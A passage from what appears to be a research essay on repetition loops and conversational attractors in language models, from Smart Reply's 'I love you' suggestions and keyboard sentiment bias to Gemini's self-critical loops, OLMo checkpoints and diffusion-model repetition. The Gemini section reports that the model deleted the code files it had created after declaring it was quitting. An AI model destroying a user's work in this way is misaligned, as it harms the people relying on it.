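|---|---|---|---|
| I love you | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Thanks for letting me know | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 |

"I love you" is still the more likely reply here, but the message makes it less likely than usual and makes the other reply eight times more likely than usual. Li and colleagues corrected their chatbots in the same way.

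It is less clear why "I love you" was so common. Gmail's product manager, Alex Gawley, told The New Yorker that Google's internal testers were very affectionate (*Google's New Autoreply Sounds Great!!!!*, 2015). If so, the prototype's warmth came from one group of writers and is weak evidence about language in general. Kannan and colleagues list "i love you" among the frequent replies they used as starting points for grouping replies by meaning, but they give no count.

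According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the prototype also suggested "Sent from my iPhone" as a reply, because so many emails contain that line. Li and colleagues' chatbots, which learned from film subtitles, tended to reply "I don't know". In all these cases the program chose the most probable reply, and the type of text it had learned from determined whether that reply was loving, evasive or an email signature.

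Dividing by each reply's overall probability made Smart Reply less generic but didn't remove its bias toward positive replies. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine of the top ten replies before this correction were acceptances, and the other was "What time?" After the correction, all ten were acceptances. The program had to run a second search, restricted to negative replies, to offer a refusal.

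Kannan and colleagues suggest that people accept more often than they refuse in email, and that they refuse less directly. Indirect refusals could be enough to explain why suggested replies tend to accept, because the more ways people have of wording a refusal, the less likely each wording is. These suggestions are single replies rather than loops, though, and agreeing to attend a meeting isn't the same as expressing affection.

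### Keyboard suggestions that lean positive

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), tested whether the text a program rates as most likely is more pleasant than its training text. They trained a five-word n-gram model on Yelp restaurant reviews. Online reviews lean positive, averaging 3.59 stars out of 5 on Yelp and 4.16 on Amazon, so the researchers used equal numbers of reviews with each star rating.

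They then simulated retyping other reviews, also balanced by rating. At chosen points, they compared the model's suggested phrase with the words the reviewer had written. At the start of a sentence, human judges found the suggestion more positive in 164 of 263 cases. In the middle of a sentence, the tendency was weaker, and they found the suggestion more positive in 112 of the 184 comparisons that were not ties. When the program suggested only single words, there was no clear difference.

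This is the best support for the hypothesis, because the search for likely phrases produced text warmer than the reviews themselves. The reason is uncertain. Arnold and colleagues point out that even one-star reviews often contain positive remarks, but those remarks should make the reviewers' own words more positive too. Another possibility, which the study didn't test, is that praise is more uniform than complaint. Many diners write that the food was great, while those who had a bad evening each describe a different problem.

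Positive suggestions also lead people to write more positively. Arnold and colleagues had 38 people each write four restaurant reviews on their phones, with suggestions skewed toward either positive or negative phrases. Other people rated the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones, a difference about three-quarters as large as the effect of liking the restaurant one star more. The amount of negative content didn't change significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average.

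A keyboard that learns from its user could strengthen its own bias, since warm suggestions lead to warmer messages, and learning from those messages could make its suggestions warmer still. The model in this experiment didn't learn from the participants, so the study doesn't show that this happens.

### From a slight lean to the likeliest sentence

Greedy decoding can turn a slight preference for pleasant words into a complete one, just as the most likely sequence of tosses for a coin that slightly favors heads is all heads. Text generators choose among many more than two options, though, and the largest category of phrases may not contain the most likely phrase. Suppose the continuations of some opening divide up as follows, with every phrase within a category equally common.

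| Tone | Share of all continuations | Number of different phrases | Probability of each phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 55% | 50 | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 25% | 5 | 5% |
| Unpleasant | 20% | 20 | 1% |

Even where most writers say something pleasant, the most likely phrase can be neutral, because the pleasant writers may use many different phrases. A warm phrase becomes the most likely only when a large share of them use the same one, as with "I love you" in private messages or "have a good day" at the end of a polite exchange. The stock phrases of a genre therefore matter more than the average tone of the language, and few stock phrases in mathematical proofs or legal notices are affectionate.

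The opening of a sentence also matters. In *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, Gagne and Dayan (2023) used 2 million sentences from Reddit to study how sentiment develops within a sentence. They ran GPT-2 on each sentence and trained small models to use GPT-2's internal activations partway through to predict the range of sentiments the sentence might end with.

The sentiment of text that follows "Thank you" is highly skewed toward warmth. After "This is the", sentiment has two peaks, so an average would describe few of the actual sentences. A single "but" can reverse the expected sentiment. A loop that starts from "Thank you" is therefore likely to be warm, even if the rest of the training text is gloomy.

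In most measurements, generated text is slightly positive in tone. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) scored the sentiment of sentences from −1 to +1. The average was 0.135 for human text, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o scored well above human text, and its post-training could explain that as well as its training text could.

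*Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) found that instruction tuning often made greedy completions more positive. It highlights GPT-4 as unusually positive, but only 48% of GPT-4's completions were positive, so greedy decoding doesn't always produce a positive sentence, even in a tuned model. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared generated text with Wikipedia and found that the shift in sentiment varied with the pretraining collection. One model's text about men was slightly more negative than Wikipedia's.

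Models may also skew positive before any post-training. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how winning or losing money would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. The base model Llama 3.1 405B gave about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it, whereas people in the same kind of task rate gains and losses about equally. Marks and Vollberg call the base-model result preliminary. Most of the tuned models they tested had the same asymmetry, but it disappeared or reversed when they asked two of them to rate many outcomes together. Ratings on a scale are also only indirect evidence about the tone of loops.

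### Neutral loops

Many loops are not warm, although most should be if likely text were reliably warm. The loops researchers quote from base models repeat the name of a Mexican university, the location of a lunar crater and the heading of a film download page. Reasoning models repeat sums and divisibility rules.

Vera Zúñiga's census of two-token loops gives a more systematic sample. Besides the newline, the most common endpoints in models trained on the Pile were "time", "first", "side" and "The", none of which is emotional. But the census records single tokens, most of which carry little emotion, and Arnold and colleagues found their positive lean only in phrases. The census would be better evidence if it recorded several sentences of the models' output.

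### Gemini's self-critical loops

In 2025 users of Google's Gemini reported loops that were emotional but not warm. One user posted a session in June in which Gemini called itself a fool and said it was quitting, according to Business Insider's *Google says it's working on a fix* (2025). Gemini then deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025).

PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025) describes a longer collapse during another user's coding session. Gemini first repeated one sentence with different endings, calling itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet, the universe and ever larger categories until it reached everything and nothing. It then repeated "I am a disgrace" verbatim 86 times.

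On August 7 Google's Logan Kilpatrick called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. Google DeepMind told Ars Technica (*Google Gemini struggles to write code*) that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that updates had already reduced it. That figure covers all traffic the bug affected, and Google didn't say how many of the loops were self-critical.

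*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) measured such distress in nine models, including Gemini and Google's open Gemma models. In one test, the researchers gave a model an impossible number puzzle and rejected its answer seven times with neutral messages such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model scored each reply for expressed frustration from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 27B reached a score of at least 5, indicating strong negative emotion, in over 70% of these conversations, compared with below 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

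Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. The model's own earlier complaints may have reinforced the tone, but the user also kept rejecting its answers, and the test doesn't separate these two effects. One of the most extreme replies included a long string of sad faces, then repeated "100 +" until the excerpt ended.

Other models given the same impossible puzzle didn't express the same despair. Words typical of Gemma's most frustrated replies included "struggling", "myself" and "breath". For OLMo, they were "denominator", "numerator" and "simplify". Claude's replies contained an occasional "ugh". Being stuck therefore doesn't always produce the same tone.

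To find the source of the difference, Soligo and colleagues cut off 20 of Gemma's frustrated replies partway and had another model paraphrase the beginnings. Base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo then continued each beginning 50 times. The three base models showed broadly similar levels of frustration. Post-training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. When a puzzle reply was cut off after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared, high frustration followed in 6% of the tuned Gemma's continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the tuned Qwen and OLMo.

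Soligo and colleagues also used direct preference optimization to train Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies. Across their tests, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. A small amount of post-training can evidently change a model's tone when it fails. They measured frustration, not repetition, so the calmer model may still repeat itself.

These results fit a version of the hypothesis in which the model matches the tone of its context and of similar human writing, since people who fail at something eight times in a row don't usually write affectionate text. They count against a simpler version, in which generators drift toward pleasant text whatever they are doing.

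### Post-training can darken a model's outlook

Lopez-Sola and colleagues found a case in which tuned models were less positive than base models, which should not happen if post-training is the source of the warmth. They gave models an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing (worth exploring) and alive (animated by intentions), and compared the answers with those of 5,171 adults.

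| Scale | Base Llama 3.1 70B | Change after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Within the human range | Significantly lower |
| Safe | Within the human range | Significantly lower |
| Enticing | Just below the human range | No significant difference |
| Alive | Within the human range | Significantly lower |

As a group, eight tuned models from six companies also scored below the human average on all four scales. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that training a model to anticipate harmful requests may lead it to describe the world as more dangerous.

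The base model answered as one would expect if it had absorbed an ordinary human outlook from its training text. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and a model's questionnaire answers may not match its tone. A model can describe the world as dangerous and still end an email with "Thank you so much!" Instruction tuning seems to have made many models' completions more cheerful, even though it made Llama's stated view of the world bleaker.

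The scores also changed with conversation, rising on all four scales after the models had talked to copies of themselves for 60 messages. A model's outlook therefore depends partly on what is already in its context, and a survey taken before a conversation starts may not reliably predict how the conversation ends.

### Which loops do people share?

Loops may also seem warmer than they are because people share the charming ones, as in the news coverage of Smart Reply. Fortune (2015) and Refinery29's *Early Predictive Texting Makes Your Phone Repeat “I Love You”* retold the story of the prototype's "I love you" replies. Business Insider's *Google had to change Gmail's new Smart Reply responses* (2018) put "I love you" in its headline and mentioned "Sent from my iPhone" only in a note underneath.

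Loops can seem warmer than they usually are if people are more likely to share the affectionate ones. Suppose 10% of loops are affectionate and the rest are dull, and people share 20% of the affectionate ones but only 1% of the dull ones. Affectionate loops would then make up about 69% of shared loops.

The Gemini stories spread widely too, so people probably select for strong emotion or comedy rather than for warmth. But selection can't explain every warm ending, because Anthropic counted the endings of all 200 of its conversations per model, and many were full of gratitude. There is no comparable count for phone keyboards and other small generators.

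### The missing test

No published study seems to have measured the sentiment of a representative sample of loops. Researchers have counted loops and, separately, scored the sentiment of ordinary generated text. Combining the two methods would take fairly little work.

The sample should come from base models with public training text, such as Pythia and OLMo, and from tuned versions of the same models. The prompts would be the openings of real documents that the models hadn't seen, in equal numbers from private messages, reviews, news, fiction, technical writing and mathematics. Researchers would run every prompt both with greedy decoding and at a normal temperature, and keep every loop that a fixed rule detected.

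People would then rate the tone of each repeated passage without knowing where it came from. They should see the passage only once, so that a phrase repeated 500 times counts no more than one repeated five times. They should also see the sentence before it, so that "not great" doesn't count as praise. To test three different explanations, they would also rate three kinds of text for comparison with the loops: what the human author wrote next, what the model wrote just before the loop, and what it wrote when it didn't loop.

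| Explanation for the warmth | What the ratings should show |
|---|---|
| Likely text is pleasant | Greedy text is warmer than human text, whether or not it loops |
| Warm phrases trap the generator more easily | Loops are warmer than the text just before them |
| Genre | Loops are warm for private messages and neutral for mathematics |
| Post-training | Loops from tuned models are warmer than those from their base models |
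| Selective sharing | Loops in the sample are less warm than those that people post online |

More than one of these could be true. The study would need about 390 loops in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% warm passages. If a fifth of outputs looped, that would take around 2,000 prompts per group.

A second experiment could test the trapping explanation by repeating Xu and colleagues' pasted-sentence experiment with warm, neutral and hostile sentences, matched for length and initial probability. If the probability of the warm sentences rose faster or reached a higher level, affectionate wording itself would help keep a model stuck. If all three kinds behaved alike, the warmth of a loop would depend only on which sentence started it.

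To test the effect of the training text, researchers would have to change it. They could train separate models on passages sorted by sentiment, as Li and colleagues did with repetition. If genre and repetition stayed the same, comparing the models would show whether gloomier text produces gloomier loops.

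## Do small models' loops and large models' attractors share a cause?

Small models' loops and large models' attractors share one cause, in that the generator's output becomes its next input. It is unclear whether the same copying circuits sustain both, and most of the evidence suggests that what they get stuck on comes from different sources. These are three senses of "sharing a cause," and each leads to different predictions.

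| What they might share | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Feedback of output into input | Cutting or diluting the feedback ends the loop, whatever its subject |
| Circuits that copy earlier text | Switching those circuits off frees a conversation as well as a verbatim loop |
| Source of content | Small and large models, before and after post-training, get stuck on similar themes |

The copying claim can apply only to transformers. A keyboard that looks up word counts has no attention heads, yet it still produces loops.

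### Explanations for conversational attractors

Scott Alexander argues in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) that small biases grow when a model keeps responding to its own output. The essay compares Claude's conversations to chains of images. When people had ChatGPT reproduce a picture, then reproduce each result in turn, everyone in it eventually became a caricature of a Black person. Alexander suggests that the model had a bias toward diversity too slight to notice in one picture. Claude, trained to be friendly, compassionate and curious, might likewise lean slightly toward spiritual talk, because it plays a character who is "kind of a hippie".

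A simple equation shows when such a bias would matter. Let $x_t$ be how spiritual message t is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each reply keeps a fraction a of the previous level and adds a small push b:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b$$

If each reply keeps a fraction *a* of the previous level and adds a push *b*, the level settles at *b*/(1 − *a*). With a push of one point per message, it settles at 10 if replies keep 90% of the previous level. If they keep 99%, it rises toward 100 and reaches 45 after 60 messages. Giving the model a task lowers *a*, because an answer about flatworm genetics has to be about flatworms whatever the model's leanings.

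In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of drift. They gave a model a text written by a person, passed its output to a fresh copy of the model and repeated this 50 times. Depending on the experiment, they told the model to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. By the end, the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length often differed significantly from what they were after one step. Looser instructions produced a stronger pull toward an attractor, as the equation suggests, and fine-tuning could change where the chains ended up.

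However, biases don't always grow. When Ko and Geiping had copies of a model discuss a topic without assigned sides, the copies' opinions settled at a level typical of that model rather than becoming more extreme. This is consistent with the equation, but not with the idea that every bias grows to its maximum. Amplification also doesn't easily explain why many conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 shrank to blank space, since a growing bias toward spiritual talk should produce more talk.

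Another explanation is that the model is playing an assistant with no one to assist. Ko and Geiping summarize a version by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in which developers never fully defined the assistant character and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. Without a human partner, it may settle into whatever behavior training reinforced most. But Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested seven models without a user, and only four consistently reached spiritual bliss. The missing user may therefore explain why a conversation drifts, but not which direction it takes.

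Some readers of the Claude transcripts have proposed that falling entropy explains the silence. Training rewards accurate prediction, so on this account two copies move toward text that is easier and easier to predict until nothing is left to say. But a model that predicts ordinary text accurately should write text that is just as unpredictable, and Cao and colleagues found that base models' samples are, if anything, too unpredictable. Falling entropy could also be a result of the conversation getting stuck rather than the cause. The proposal also doesn't explain why one model ends in blank space and another in revisions to a contract.

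Finally, the model might prefer these endings. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* considers whether bliss best satisfies the model's remaining preferences when it has no user to help. One commenter noted that when Claude read such transcripts, it described them as positive, joyous states. Another replied that Claude may have little insight into its own workings, and that calling a state joyous is different from steering toward it. If the copies were following their preferences, we might expect them to write something like a guide to building a cheap water filter instead, since Claude seems to favor that kind of task elsewhere. The copies of Claude Opus 4 that could end their conversations also usually did so before the spiritual stage, which is odd if they preferred that stage.

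According to the post, it is more likely that each turn makes the conversation simpler, more self-referential, more confident or harder to contradict. "Everything is one" fits most of these descriptions, but GPT-5.2's procedures do not, because they grew more detailed as its copies revised them.

### OLMo during training

The researcher who ran the 30-turn conversations in February 2026 theorized instead that the habits learned in post-training might wear off, leaving the base model's tendency to repeat, because two copies of a model talking to each other soon produce text unlike anything in post-training. To test this, the researcher ran the same experiment on checkpoints of OLMo 3 and 3.1, copies of the models saved at different points in training.

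| Training stage | What the conversations became |
|---|---|
| Early supervised fine-tuning | Repeated lists of the assistant's duties, with growing chains of "P.P.P.S." |
| Later supervised fine-tuning | Whole paragraphs that both copies repeated word for word |
| Preference training (DPO) | Varied text, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story that moved forward |
| Early reinforcement learning | Discussions of physics, gene editing and glowing squid |
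| Late reinforcement learning | Mostly calm exchanges such as "Just being. Together." |

At one point late in supervised fine-tuning, all five conversations locked into verbatim loops. After 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning, four out of five consisted of calm, affectionate lines. One copy of the final model wrote, "I'm here. Always."

The early checkpoints fit the theory that conversations wear away the effects of post-training, since a model with little post-training should repeat itself much as a base model does. The later ones fit it poorly, because under the theory conversations should have ended in much the same way at every stage, and the endings kept changing. Even the most repetitive checkpoints repeated offers of help, which are typical of an assistant rather than of web text. But the experiment had only five conversations per checkpoint and no base model for comparison, so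 it can't rule the theory out.

A reader's compression ratios, which are higher for more repetitive transcripts, put numbers on the change.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | 17 to 54 | 16 | 17 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| OLMo 3 Think, 7 billion parameters | 22 to 57 | – | – |

Four sets of transcripts from the same 32-billion-parameter checkpoint, at step 1,000, had ratios from 17 to 54, so the numbers are too noisy to show how repetition changed during supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that repetition was lower after DPO. The ratios stayed about the same after reinforcement learning, which seems to have changed what the models said more than how much they repeated.

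The pretraining text was the same throughout each of these training runs, so the change from lists of duties to "I'm here" must come from post-training, or from post-training bringing out something the base model had already learned.

### Two base models without a prompt

Conversations can get stuck even without an assistant character. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (13 billion), without giving them instructions. Each model read only the text the other had just written and continued it by at most 50 tokens, using nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

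The researchers started 50 exchanges from sentences in sources such as Wikipedia, news articles and novels. They read them and judged that 35 fell into a repetitive loop within 25 turns. One exchange began with railway stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended with sentences about liking to go to the local grocery store, pharmacy, post office and library.

This supports the feedback claim, because the two models were trained differently and shared only the text. It doesn't rule out copying, since 50 tokens can hold several sentences that begin with "I like to go to the local". The loop is about errands, a very different subject from the cosmic unity in large models' attractors. But one example can't show how warm such loops usually are, and the study didn't measure their tone.

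### Cycles without the earlier text

Induction heads can copy only from text in the context. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found cycles in which models returned to earlier text that was no longer in the context. They had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds, showing them only the latest version each time.

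The output soon alternated between two wordings. In one chain about the US Senate, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9. To measure this, Wang and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn each version into the one from two rounds earlier, and scaled the count to run from 0 (identical) to 1. Their score, τ, is 1 minus the average scaled count, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. For English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

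The cycle continued even when the researchers switched between four models or four prompts from round to round. It also continued when they edited 5% of the text after every round, although τ fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they swapped in synonyms and to 0.62 when they changed the order of words.

The paper attributes these cycles to self-reinforcement, but the effect Xu and colleagues measured requires earlier copies in the context, and there were none here. The finite-state proof for n-gram models suggests a simpler explanation. If the model strongly prefers one paraphrase for each text, the procedure works like a fixed table that maps texts to texts. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so the shortest possible cycle has two steps. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required a text different from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

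In each round, the program drew ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, which helped make the table nearly fixed. Choosing one of the ten at random weakened the cycle.

These chains also count against falling entropy as an explanation for spiritual endings. GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of longer texts kept their original subject even when they became so predictable that their perplexity fell to 1.19, an average token probability of about 84%. Predictability alone evidently doesn't lead to silence or bliss, although a conversation with no task can change subject more freely.

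Keeping more text in the context can make a loop harder to leave. A reader of the February experiment fed a model with 135 million parameters its own output for 100,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. With a window of 64 tokens, the model often escaped from its loops. With 256 tokens, its output was almost completely predictable by step 15,000, and it never recovered. An exact context should take longer to recur in a longer window, but the window also holds more copies of a repeated phrase, so we would expect this result if copying keeps the loop going. However, this is one informal report about a very small model.

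### How large a disturbance frees a loop?

If the text in the context keeps a loop going, adding enough different text should break the loop. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much text that takes. In the main tests, GPT-4o mini continued a growing transcript for 30 steps. Kaplanski inserted text partway through, written to fit in with the rest, and used embeddings to sort the states of the transcript into clusters.

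Two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters 35% of the time from random sampling alone. Inserting about 40 tokens, or two sentences, was enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run. The largest increase over the 35% baseline was 32 percentage points, with 400 tokens inserted.

Lasting escape took much more text. Kaplanski counted a run as escaped if the insertion moved it out of its original cluster and it was still outside at the end.

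| Text inserted | Escaped, program keeps the last 12,000 characters | Escaped, program keeps the full history |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 36% | about 50% |
| 1,500 tokens | – | 75–80% |

With the shorter memory, the program usually dropped the inserted text before the run ended, and the model was more likely to drift back. With full history, a run needed about 1,500 tokens to have an even chance of staying in the cluster where the insertion had put it. These results support the feedback claim, because a disturbance lasts only if it remains in the model's input.

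After a large insertion, 54–58% of runs escaped their loop if the inserted text was one passage repeated, compared with 74–79% if it was varied passages. This seems to count against the copying claim, because repeated text should capture the model more easily if copying is the main cause. Kaplanski suggests that the model recovers more easily from repeated content. These loops were recurring themes and styles in one small model's output, so the result may not apply to verbatim loops.

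### Feedback without writing from left to right

Diffusion language models let researchers test feedback separately from left-to-right generation. They start with a whole passage of noise or blank tokens and refine all positions together over many steps. If they also repeat themselves, left-to-right generation can't be the only cause of repetition.

In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a family of models called ELF. At each step, ELF predicts the finished passage and feeds this prediction into the next step, a technique called self-conditioning. It chooses actual words only at the end. More than 1.92% of four-word sequences were repeated in 90% of the smallest model's outputs, compared with only 5% of BBC news articles.

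The researchers then multiplied the feedback by a factor between 0 and 1, leaving everything else unchanged, and found that repetition rose with the strength of the feedback. A model trained without self-conditioning produced almost no repetition. Together, these results are good evidence that feeding a model's own output back into it can cause repetition even when the model doesn't write left to right.

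This analysis uses an equation of the same form as the one for growing biases. Near a stable point, each step of feedback multiplies the distance to that point in each direction i by a factor $\mu_i$ below 1. If the factor is 0.95 in one direction and 0.7 in another, then after 20 steps 36% of the distance remains in the first and less than 0.1% in the second. Most of the remaining distance is soon in the direction that shrinks most slowly, which in ELF was associated with repetition. Subtracting an estimate of this direction from the feedback reduced the average share of repeated four-word sequences from 7.28% to 4.48%.

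Feedback alone didn't cause repetition in LLaDA, another diffusion model. LLaDA fills in a passage of blank tokens and, after each step, blanks out some of its choices again. *GRAFT* (2026) reports that 64–81% of four-token sequences were repeats when LLaDA blanked out the tokens with the lowest confidence, but that there was no repetition when it proceeded in random order. The model's earlier choices became part of its input under both rules, so the difference came from favoring the most confident ones. GPT-2 similarly loops with greedy decoding but rarely with random sampling.

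Repetition can also increase when a model gets less feedback from its own output. In *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026), diffusion models described photographs in 64 tokens, using between 4 and 32 steps. They repeated tokens more when they used fewer steps, even though they filled in more tokens at once and had fewer chances to respond to their own choices. The paper suggests that the models repeat tokens because every position starts as the same blank token, which biases them toward a few common function words.

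### Which of the three claims hold up?

The feedback claim has the best support. Feedback occurs in keyboards, base models and conversations between assistants. Removing the repeated text, as LoopGuard does, ends many loops, and weakening the feedback reduces repetition in ELF. But nearly every text generator has this feedback, including those that rarely loop. Whether one gets stuck also depends on how strongly it favors probable text and how much freedom the task leaves.

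The copying claim is plausible for conversations that end in verbatim repetition, such as those from OLMo's later fine-tuning. No direct evidence supports it for conversations that settle on a theme but keep changing the wording. The paraphrase cycles show that text can recur when the model has no earlier copy to read, and Mahaut and Franzon found that even ordinary loops in a single model seem to begin without a distinct copying circuit.

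The most direct test of a shared cause would be to switch off induction heads while two copies of a model talk. OLMo suits this test because one checkpoint falls into verbatim loops and another into calm exchanges. Researchers could switch the heads off from the first message in some conversations, and only after the copies had settled into one of these patterns in others. This would separate the heads' role in starting the patterns from their role in sustaining them.

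| Result of switching off the heads | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Verbatim loops stop and the calm theme disappears | Copying helps sustain both |
| Verbatim loops stop but the calm theme remains | Copying sustains the wording, and something else sustains the theme |
| Neither changes more than when random heads are off | Conversations get stuck in some other way |

A damaged model might also stop repeating itself, so researchers would have to check that the copies still responded sensibly to each other. The experiment should test induction heads and repetition neurons separately and together, because Doan and colleagues' results suggest that each can work partly without the other.

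The claim that small models' loops and large models' attractors get their content from the same source has the least support. A bias toward pleasant text in human writing could contribute to both a keyboard's "I love you" and a chatbot's gratitude. But the OLMo endings changed during post-training, and released models from different companies end up producing very different text.

Several of the large models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested changed in similar ways after talking to themselves. They became more likely to say that nature is conscious and that truth is relative, and less likely to favor mechanistic explanations. Lopez-Sola and colleagues attribute the bliss state to the dynamics of dialogue rather than to any particular model or prompt. But similar training text or post-training could also produce these shared shifts, and dialogue alone can't explain why three of the seven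 models mostly stayed out of the bliss state.

Researchers could test where the content comes from by training one base model into two assistants, one warm and curious and the other brief and practical. Each assistant would talk to a copy of itself, and the base model would do the same without instructions, as in the study by Maiti and colleagues. If all three settled on similar themes, the pretraining text would be the likely source. If only the warm assistant ended in gratitude, that theme would have come from post-training, even if the same feedback kept all three conversations stuck.
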